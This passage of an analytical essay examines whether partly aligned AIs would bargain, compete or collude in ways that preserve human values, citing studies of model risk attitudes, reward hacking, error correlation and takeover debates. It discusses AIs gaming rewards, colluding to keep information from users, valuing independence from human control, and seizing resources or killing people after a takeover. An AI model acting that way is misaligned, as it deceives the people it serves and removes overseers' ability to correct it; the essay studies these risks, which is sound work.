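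Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. In one scenario, an AI could accept a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and preferred it even to a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 was strongly averse to risk in 6 of 13 such scenarios, so larger models do not inevitably move towards pure calculation.

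The general trend still counts against expecting AIs to prefer moderate outcomes. Mikaelson and colleagues found that leading models often treat twice as much of something as twice as good, whatever it is. Two AIs with values like this would, like the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, have no reason of their own to prefer dividing the universe to gambling for all of it.

Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. When the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the amount that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up for certainty rose from about 5% to 15% of that payoff. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. Two smaller models showed no such pattern. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue for stakes as large as a planet.

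Caution could also work against the people an AI represents. Opus 5 switched at about 8 tokens when deciding for a person and at 9.1 when deciding for itself. Suppose an AI as cautious as Opus 5 was when deciding for a person bargains on people's behalf with an AI that doesn't mind risk, and both sides get nothing without a deal. If the cautious AI's utility follows a simple power curve, Nash's rule gives people about 43% of the resources instead of half.

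These tests support only cautious predictions. They used even odds, while the worst dangers may involve small chances of enormous gains or losses. They also can't show whether a model dislikes risk or just values each extra unit less. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an AI does as an agent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) is a little more encouraging because it found stable differences between some models across three tasks.

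A change of model version can also invalidate any forecast. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave it out of their analysis. It refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the safe option came first.

### Do models know when they have enough?

Heylighen, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, thinks that achieving a goal means keeping many quantities within desirable limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on problems of roughly this kind, drawn from biology and economics. Some involved targets like body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that models ignored such targets in various scenarios and tried to get as much as possible. They add that the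 mistakes systematically resembled those of a runaway maximiser, so the models were not just losing track of the conversation.

This is some evidence against the idea that models learn moderation from human text. Their training text includes many descriptions of having enough, yet they did not stop once they had enough. However, the problems used a simplified format, and fuller descriptions might have led the models to apply more of what they learned about human limits.

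Models trained by reward can also pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to make language models run more efficiently, lists reward hacking under pressure among the three most important behaviours it observed. The other two were settling on a solution too early and failing to turn knowledge into careful experiments, and neither hints much at an insatiable agent. One agent had a working system and plenty of time left, but stopped trying new ideas after a restart ran out of memory.

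More capable agents might pursue their goals more persistently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can neither specify exactly what they want nor make a model pursue exactly what they specify, so strong optimisation would push the model towards goals nobody intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect measure of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of detail. The paper also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising the same measure can improve on present performance.

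Heylighen agrees that no simple measure captures what people value, but he concludes that an agent devoted to one would be too inflexible to be dangerous. The proof instead assumes a highly capable agent and derives what it would do. If such agents are possible, the restraint of today's agents gives little reassurance. An agent that stops after a memory failure has not decided that it has enough, and an agent with the same goal and better engineering skills would restart the machine and continue.

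## Can several partly aligned AIs add up to a good outcome?

Perhaps no single AI has to get human values right. If one AI gives too much weight to some human values and another gives too much weight to the rest, their errors might cancel out when their influence combines.

Suppose a user gives health and knowledge equal weights of 0.5. One AI gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Either AI acting alone would badly neglect one of the two values. An equal mix of their goals gives health a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as the user's. But if the first AI has four times as much power as the second and their goals are mixed in proportion to power, health gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and knowledge gets 0.26.

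Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the two AIs gave health weights of 0.9 and 0.7, its weight in any mix would be at least 0.7. And if the user also values friendship but both AIs ignore it, it gets no weight in any mix.

The convex hull of several utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The AIs' errors can cancel only if the user's utility function lies inside or close to the convex hull of the AIs' functions.

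### Competing for a user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that under this condition a user can do almost as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI. In their model, the user has to choose an action, but the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. The AIs know more about these facts, but each has its own preferences about what she does and can influence her only by talking to her.

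Each AI first commits to a way of responding in any conversation, much as a developer fixes a model before releasing it. The user then decides how to question the AIs and what to do. The theorems describe what happens in a Nash equilibrium, where no AI could do better by changing its way of responding while the others keep theirs.

The convex hull condition requires that for every action and every possible state of the world,

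|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*.

Here *u* is the user's utility, each *U* is one AI's utility, the weights *w* are non-negative and sum to 1, and *c* is a constant. The number *ε* measures how far the best mix is from what the user wants.

For example, a doctor might consult several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI prefers good treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel, and the average of the AIs' utilities matches the doctor's utility.

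To see why competition helps, suppose the user who values health and knowledge equally can fund only one project. A hospital would produce 1 unit of health, a library 1 unit of knowledge, and a medical school 0.7 units of each. Only the AIs know the medical school is possible.

| Project | User's utility | First AI's utility | Second AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
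| Library | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Medical school | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the user were about to fund the hospital, the second AI would gain by telling her about the medical school, and if she were about to fund the library, the first AI would. It is therefore never an equilibrium for both AIs to stay silent, so she learns about the medical school even though neither AI likes it best. The general proof is similar. If the user does badly, the weighted average of the AIs' utilities is low too, so at least one AI would gain by answering as a perfectly aligned AI would.

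The first main theorem covers cases where a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action given everything she and the AIs know. In those cases, her utility in every equilibrium is within 2*ε* of what she would get with that AI. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

In the second theorem, the user honestly reports how good each action looks to her, rather than planning her questions strategically, and she usually picks the action that looks best. The theorem also assumes that her information and the AIs' information partly overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. She still gets close to the best possible result. Besides the 2*ε*, she loses some value because the conversation doesn't convey everything and some because she sometimes picks a worse action.

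The third theorem needs neither set of assumptions. The user tests all the AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best, as a company might after a trial period. In every equilibrium she again gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

These results depend on the AIs responding to one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor AI wants convictions, especially of the guilty, and a defence AI wants acquittals, especially of the innocent. Their utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But if each AI acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence reveals the guilt of only half of the guilty defendants and makes the other half look innocent. The judge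 acquits the other half and gets 5/3 on average instead of 2. A prosecutor that took the defence into account would expose those guilty defendants.

### How well do mixtures match people?

Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of AIs match a target better than any single AI. In one experiment, a language model played an ordinary person and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 slightly misaligned AIs. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%.

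The weights mattered a great deal. For films, a simple average of all the AIs did worse than the best single AI. The researchers found the better mixtures by fitting the weights to some of the target's known answers and testing them on the rest. Without such answers, people might not know how to find a useful mixture even if one exists.

In a third test, they compared nine language models with individual Americans who had answered opinion surveys. The best mixture of models again came closer to people's answers than the best single model. They also simulated small markets in which up to six AIs competed for the user to consult them. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases adding a second AI helped her significantly.

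These experiments are better evidence for the condition than for the prediction about real markets. The ethical "person" was a language model, and the survey models weren't competing for users. The theory also assumes that the user can correctly interpret everything she hears, which is least realistic when the AIs know far more than she does.

### From serving a user to bargaining with each other

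In the project example, the AIs' power doesn't matter. The user would still choose the medical school even if the first AI owned four times as many computers as the second. The weights in the theorem only describe the AIs' goals, and nobody has to enforce them.

If the AIs could fund projects themselves, their relative power would affect the outcome. Suppose they merge into a successor that maximises the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to match their power. The weighted sum is 0.74 for the hospital, 0.70 for the medical school and 0.26 for the library, so the successor builds the hospital, and the user gets 0.5 instead of 0.7.

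The second AI would probably reject that successor. Suppose a fight wastes nothing and the first AI would win it 80% of the time. The second AI's expected utility is then 0.26 from fighting but only 0.1 from the hospital. Nash's rule leads to a lottery with about a 47% chance of the hospital and a 53% chance of the medical school. The user's expected utility is about 0.61, so some of the benefit of having a second AI remains, but only because that AI is strong enough to refuse the hospital.

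The larger difference is that people in Collina and colleagues' model make the final decision. AIs have to inform and persuade them, and an AI that serves them badly loses its influence to a rival. AIs that control their own resources can leave people out of the decision. The theorems therefore apply much better to a period when AIs advise people than to one when AIs divide the world among themselves.

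### What if the AIs coordinate?

The theorems are about what each AI would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Under the second premise of the hopeful argument, AIs can bind themselves to a joint plan, and the theorems don't cover that case. For example, two AIs could agree to keep the medical school secret.

The convex hull condition gives some protection even then. If it holds exactly, the user's utility is an average of the AIs' utilities, so anything that harms her also harms at least one AI whose goals count in the average. When she builds the hospital instead of the medical school, the first AI gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.6. To secure the second AI's silence, the first would have to give it a benefit of more than 0.6 while losing less than 0.2 itself. This is hard if the AIs have nothing else to trade, but it could be much easier if they bargain over many matters at once.

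Better reasoning may also make collusion easier to sustain. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that firms compete because they lack the computing power to police a secret agreement. When a rival's behaviour changes, they can't easily tell whether it has cheated or is only responding to a change in demand. The formal result depends on an open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. If the argument is right, though, both AI and greater market transparency will push markets towards collusion. This counts against the hope that AIs able to read each other's plans would keep competing for people's favour.

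An AI loyal to its user may not protect them enough either. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies markets in which platforms rank sellers' products and AI agents shop for consumers. Making the shopping agents better aligned reduced harm to consumers only modestly, because others could still exploit the agents' sensitivity to where information appeared.

Developers could make collusion harder by giving AIs isolated tasks and no memory of earlier ones. An AI that checks one treatment plan and then forgets it has little chance to partner with another AI. But Collina and colleagues expect AI agents to remember more and adapt more over time, which would also weaken their assumption that each AI commits to its responses in advance.

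### Many users with different values

The "human values" in the hopeful argument belong to billions of people who disagree. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. If each AI can respond differently to different users, a similar condition guarantees every user an outcome nearly as good as a perfectly aligned AI would give them, at least when the perfectly aligned AI knows only what all the competing AIs know.

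The guarantee can fail if each AI must treat everyone alike. In one of the paper's examples, a user can guess which of two equally likely states is true. Her utility is 1 if she guesses correctly, 0 if she guesses wrongly and 2/3 if she doesn't guess. An AI that wants her to succeed tells her the answer. Then a second user with the same preferences arrives, and the AI strongly prefers that this user not guess. Because it must treat both users alike, it tells neither of them the answer. The first user now does better by not guessing, so her utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

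AIs that bargain over the future of the whole planet would be in a similar position. They can't give each person a different climate or system of government, so the reassuring result for personalised AIs applies only to matters that people can decide separately.

### A coalition around human values

Another version of the hope is that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition around the human values they share, which wouldn't require people to choose among AIs. Those values would be their natural point of agreement. AIs that care nothing for people would probably have unrelated goals, so they would be misaligned with one another as well as with people. They might form a counter-coalition, but only out of necessity, and they would turn on each other if they won.

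Supporters of this view compare the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. They think the Allies were united by democracy, and that Germany and Japan would have fought each other if they had won.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each give a weight of 0.3 to human values and 0.7 to a private goal that no other AI shares, and the utility each gets from a goal is proportional to the resources spent on it. If each AI spends its tenth of the resources on its private goal, each gets a utility of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If they all spend everything on human values, each gets 0.3. So all ten prefer spending everything on human values to each pursuing its private goal, although each gives its private goal more weight.

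The coalition doesn't need to include every AI. With these weights, three equally strong partly aligned AIs do better by pooling their resources for human values than by pursuing their private goals. If they gave human values a weight of only 0.05, the coalition would need at least 20 of them.

But the result depends on how evenly the AIs share power. An AI with 80% of the resources would get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from pursuing its private goal alone, so it would reject a future worth 0.3 to it. With these weights, any AI that controls more than about 43% of the resources would do the same. The coalition also can't direct more resources than its members control, so if partly aligned AIs hold 40% of the power and the two coalitions make peace on those terms, at most 40% of the resources go to human values. Mohseni and Millidge also warn that AIs that spend resources on people may lose ground to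 those that don't.

The coalition also needs a way to enforce its deal because, as in Mohseni's model, each AI would rather let the others do the giving. Binding agreements among AIs would help people here, but could hurt them when AIs compete to advise them.

AIs that each hold some human values won't necessarily form an alliance around them. If one AI cares about human health, another about art and a third about freedom, they may have no human value in common. AIs might also share a goal that people don't want them to have. Suppose ten AIs each give a weight of 0.35 to independence from human control, 0.3 to human values and 0.35 to their own private goals. If they had to choose one common cause, they would choose independence from human control. Millidge hopes that AIs' values will overlap with ours, but they might overlap more with each other's.

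The wartime comparison has the same weakness. The Soviet Union fought alongside the Western democracies because they had a common enemy, not because they shared democratic values. Supporters can answer that this partnership broke down soon after the war, so shared values may matter more for whether a coalition lasts than for who joins it. But the argument that AIs would negotiate much faster with each other than with people also applies to a coalition of partly aligned AIs, so people might have no say in its terms even if it formed for their sake.

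### Do different models make different mistakes?

Errors are most likely to cancel if they are independent. Collina and colleagues show that if each AI's utility equals the user's on average, with independent random errors, a large enough group will satisfy the convex hull condition. By their formula, with 10 actions, 10 possible states and an allowed error of 0.1, 415 AIs are enough to satisfy it with 95% probability. But if all developers make the same mistake, adding more AIs doesn't remove it.

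Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

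Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlations cost. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Among *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. If AIs' errors about human values were equally correlated, no group of them could match 415 independent AIs.

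Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to see which false claims they accepted. With one method, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

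A group can also fail to choose the right answer when some of its members have it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Similarly, an AI society might include some AIs with good values and still adopt the goals that most of its members share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 of its models sometimes failed on the same open-ended mathematics or coding problem, in which case no way of choosing among their answers could produce a correct one.

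Some of this agreement may arise because hard questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that a typical measure of agreement between models fell from 0.498 to about zero after adjusting for difficulty. Kohli instead adjusted for difficulty using how much people disagreed about each item, and found that it explained less than a tenth of the panel's shortfall on the main task. Whatever the cause, shared errors may not cancel out. If some human value is hard to teach to any AI, every developer may get it wrong, even if their systems have nothing else in common.

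### Do different models have different values?

Mistakes about facts are only indirect evidence about values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading American and Chinese models choices based on 3,000 real dilemmas posted online. Each answer reflected a value such as security, achievement or kindness. The models' priorities correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

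The models' average priorities also correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. Any one of these models might therefore serve someone with typical values reasonably well, even if their errors don't cancel out. Combining the models would do little for someone with unusual values, because averaging ten nearly identical sets of priorities produces almost the same set.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents and found a larger gap between models and people. The models formed tight clusters, mostly outside the range of human groups. Most models were further from the country most similar to them than any two countries were from each other. This can be consistent with the near-perfect correlation that Huang and colleagues found, because a correlation measures whether two sets of priorities have the same pattern,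 not whether they are equally strong.

If the AIs bargaining over the future had values clustered like this, the convex hull condition would fail for many people, because averages of points in a small cluster stay near the cluster. In survey tests by Collina and colleagues, mixtures of models matched people's opinions better as the number of models grew, but very conservative respondents remained the hardest political group to match.

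Future AIs may become even more alike. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which studied how consistently models choose, also found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping training data was the cause. Similar AIs may find peace easier because they have less to fight about, but they could also lack the variety that lets errors cancel out.

Other studies found more variety. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that required putting one value above another, and found systematic differences between developers' models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes a well-known claim that models give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions. It found that part of the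 similarity came from the models answering the same question, and that different instructions made the answers more varied.

A single model's values can also change with its job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked outcomes in mostly the same order across deployments, but the amount of one outcome they would trade for another changed by large factors. Copies of one model working for a hospital and an army might therefore bargain as if they had different goals. These differences would help errors cancel only if some copies gave an outcome more weight than people do and others gave it less. Developers could test for that before relying on it.

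## How much of what people value would a share preserve?

Suppose 1% of everything within the AIs' reach ends up serving human values, either because people own it or because some AIs spend it on people's behalf. According to Forethought, a civilisation that started from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so 1% would be 200 million galaxies. That share could provide nearly everything people want or only a hundredth of it, depending on how value grows with resources.

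### What a small share buys

A value is linear in resources if each extra unit adds as much as the one before. It saturates if each extra unit adds less than the one before and the total levels off. Wanting as many happy lives as possible is a linear value, while wanting to live a long and comfortable life is one that saturates. The table compares a linear value with a saturating one that follows the curve 1 − *e*⁻⁵⁰⁰ˣ, where *x* is the share of resources.

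| Share of resources | Galaxies | Linear value achieved | Saturating value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 million | 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 20 million | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% | 200 million | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 2 billion | 10% | almost 100% |

Most people's basic wants would be satisfied with far fewer resources than this curve takes to level off. The hundred billion people of the common-sense utopia could live around a single star. A small share could also preserve the variety of things people value, since friendship and music don't need vast resources, provided that the terms let people use their share as they like. But if value is linear in resources and the standard is humanity's full potential, a "mostly great" future needs at least half of all resources, even if people use them perfectly.

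Many people hold both kinds of value. Someone who gives them equal weight would get about 50% of the maximum from a 1% share and about 55% from a 10% share. Getting the other 45% would require all the remaining resources.

For people like this, the timing of a deal matters. Forethought points out that if they bargained today, meeting their saturating wants might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants are linear, and a deal can't satisfy those so easily. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people focus on the good of others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and, assuming it earns 5% a year, give away only about 6% of that income. A linear wish can also be selfish, such as a wish for ever more shrines to oneself.

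### When one missing value spoils the rest

Suppose a compromise scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of five values: happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety. If the value of the future is the average of these scores, it is 0.8. If it is their product, it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the compromise loses about two thirds of the possible value even though it scores fairly well on all five.

An uneven compromise can do much worse. Scores of 0.95 on four of the values and 0.1 on the fifth average 0.78, but their product is only 0.08. If values multiply, anyone bargaining for people should give up a little of every value before giving up most of any one.

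Forethought offers some reasons to think that values multiply, so that lacking one thing people value makes the others worth less. A world of happy, free clones might fall far short of the ideal because it would lack variety. Similarly, a person with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best.

Forethought also gives a toy model in which five independent factors each take a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.03. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth only about 0.48. Compared with that future, the compromise that scores 0.8 on everything is a success, since its value of 0.33 is more than two thirds of 0.48. Only about 1.5% of the random futures reach even half of 0.48.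 The model shows that a future needs high scores on all five factors to be worth much, but it doesn't show how likely a good future is, because parties who bargain over the factors would not leave them to chance.

### Why great futures may be a narrow target

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, which contains this model, and its sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*. Forethought published both essays in August 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that many futures that look wonderful fall outside it.

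One reason is that a contented society can make a serious mistake without noticing. It might own digital minds as software and treat them much less well than it could. Or it might give them full voting rights, after which they could outnumber people and run everything, a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. If knowledge and friendship matter, filling space with blissful machines would lose almost everything of value, but if only pleasure matters, filling it with rich human lives would waste most of the society's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that often no choice is safe on most reasonable views, and they don't say which choices are right.

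Linear views are especially demanding because they require people to control almost all resources and to use them in close to the best possible way. Some uses may be many times better than others. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such memories are weak evidence about how best to use a galaxy. Still, if the best uses are rare and far better than the rest, 200 million galaxies of pleasant, ordinary lives could be worth much less than 1% of the maximum.

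Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that putting a ceiling on value doesn't solve the problem in most cases. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity adds so little to the total that value still rises almost linearly with its contribution.

If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, a lot depends on how one counts bad things. Suppose one star system of happy lives gets more than halfway to the ceiling on good, and one star system of miserable lives gets just as far towards a floor on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if even one system were miserable. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result. But then adding one happy solar system to a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would take it from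 no better than extinction to nearly perfect, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find strange.

In a bargain with AIs, what happens outside the human share could therefore matter more than the size of that share. People could live in paradise while an AI ran miserable minds on its own territory. Anyone who counts good and bad separately would want the deal to limit what every party may do with its resources.

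People who are unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to a future. In one of Forethought's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future on two views with a ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a linear view. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. But this method assumes that the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people would have had to cut the weight of the linear view to less than a billionth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The methods they find more plausible give linear views more weight, which makes a small share look worse.

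### Reaching the target through trade

People might hit a narrow target if enough of them aimed at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would agree on what is best and act on it, even with superhuman AI advisers. They expect people to start from different values, reflect in different ways, and often not want to act on their conclusions. They put more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who would aim at what is best and trade with everyone else.

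They call this moral trade, an exchange that someone makes to improve the world. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

Such trades can give a small group influence far beyond its share. Suppose a majority with 99% of all resources runs digital workers and hardly cares how they feel, while a minority with the other 1% cares about little else. If treating the workers decently would use up 0.3% of the majority's resources, the minority could cover all of it with about 30% of its own. It would then improve nearly every digital life instead of the 1% it could look after by itself.

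Groups can also gain by building something together. Suppose one group wants beings to be blissful, another wants them to be wise, and each has half of the resources. If they work separately, each gets half of what it could have had with all the resources. A joint society of beings who are both blissful and wise might give each group 90%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help with this kind of trade by making contracts reliable and negotiation easy. Threats could still ruin the result, and so could concentrating power among so few parties that none of them holds good values. A majority might also ban things that a minority prizes but the majority doesn't especially value. The parties' values also have to be compatible enough that the same resources can serve more than one party, or that each party wants different resources.

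Compatibility is the hardest condition for linear values to meet, and superficial similarity may not help. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may each gain less from trading with each other than from trading with an environmentalist.

The outcome for a linear view therefore depends heavily on how many resources its holders control before trade begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about ten in *N* of those with linear preferences. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of this sort, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. Unless others had compatible values, trade would not let these altruists achieve much more than they could with their own resources.

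These arguments partly changed MacAskill's mind. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, and settled on 5–10% after studying them further. An expected value of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best future and nothing otherwise, or the certainty of a future a tenth as good, so it is not an estimate of how often trade would succeed.

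Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a great future to sailing to a small, distant island. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session with Moorhouse, one reader questioned whether people should aim at such a narrow target, and preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. Because the essays suggest that the ship will probably miss the island, the reader thought it wiser to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters, even if it never reaches the best ones. On this view, a deal with AIs that left people 1% of resources and the freedom to correct their mistakes could be better than a grander deal that fixed today's idea of perfection forever.

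Moorhouse accepted in the same discussion that more optimistic positions were "not totally doomed". For example, a person might care only about their own part of the universe, as long as nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. Another might have values that others could satisfy by giving up very little. He also warned that describing a future as worth a tiny fraction of the best one can make it sound barren, when its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far.

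### How trade softens errors in an AI's values

An AI could do what people want because it shares their values or because it gets something in return. For example, an AI that cared only about paperclips might do a job well for a wage, then spend the wage on paperclips.

Those who stress this distinction argue that trade greatly reduces the damage from small errors in an AI's values. If a single AI shapes the whole future by its own version of human values, a slight mistake may cause an enormous loss. If it gets four of the five multiplied values exactly right but leaves out friendship, the product is zero, however many galaxies it fills. But if the same AI trades with people who keep 1% of the resources and run that part themselves, friendship survives in their share. They get 1% of the maximum if value is linear and over 99% on the saturating curve in the table.

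Trade can let people get what they value on a smaller scale, rather than not at all, when there is an error in the AI's values. Developers would still have to make AIs that keep their agreements and don't harm people, but they wouldn't have to write down everything that matters in life. The argument is strongest for people who gain little from more resources past a certain point. It assumes that people keep something to trade, or that AIs go on respecting what people own. Mohseni's model showed how either assumption could fail once AIs no longer need human help.

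### How cheap are people to satisfy?

Optimists about trade often add that supporting people would take almost none of an advanced civilisation's resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the eight billion or so people alive today need roughly 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI with the resources of many galaxies could use a tiny share of them to make everyone rich by today's standards. If fighting would use up more than that, the AI would do better to give people that share.

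But people need most of their support early, when resources are still scarce. If they received 0.01% of the economy, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before their share equalled today's total output. That would take about 35 years at 30% growth a year, or 13 years if the economy doubled every year. The supply of land is harder to increase. Even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone alive would occupy about 4% of the Earth's land, and farms now cover around a third of it.

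An AI in a hurry might also want those early resources most. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields roughly ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that used this energy to launch its probes sooner would reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

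In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks this advantage is very small. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the long run, he estimates, the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might lower that to nearer a trillionth. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is still 20 galaxies, so an AI that cared only about its own projects would have a reason to take them.

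### Would a slightly kind AI spare people?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because it could easily do so. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay for something he doesn't want. Yudkowsky also doubts that every AI would be content with a modest amount of sunlight, because developers profit from AIs that pursue hard problems tenaciously.

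The comparison shows that an AI would need some concern for people even if preserving what they value took few resources, but that very little concern would be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued the second point in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. People care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them, and Christiano sees no good reason to be nearly certain that AIs would lack even this much concern. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favours, but Christiano finds no argument that these were unusually favourable to kindness. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

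Soares answered that caring about weak creatures can take many forms, and most of them might be bad for people. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understood friendship. An AI could likewise prefer to improve people according to its own ideas. It could also ruin people by granting foolish wishes that gave them power before they were wise enough to use it.

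Christiano replied that kind people don't usually behave like this. When someone hates their help, they try something else, and they often let others run their own lives. Another participant added that an AI worried about doing harm could leave people alone.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that slight kindness would survive if an AI thought hard about its values. Such an AI might see no reason to favour the creatures that happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano didn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing beings if they had time to reflect. Someone else argued that a kind AI would avoid any process of reflection that it expected to lead to a horrifying result. Habryka, though, worried that the result would seem fine to the AI but horrify people.

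An AI may care about a creature's welfare without wanting its kind to continue. One reader of the debate would spend a large part of their resources to end factory farming, yet would not mind a future without chickens. Another asked why an AI that is slightly kind might not also be slightly cruel and, for example, enjoy watching its enemies suffer. That reader thought death might be better than living under such an AI. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

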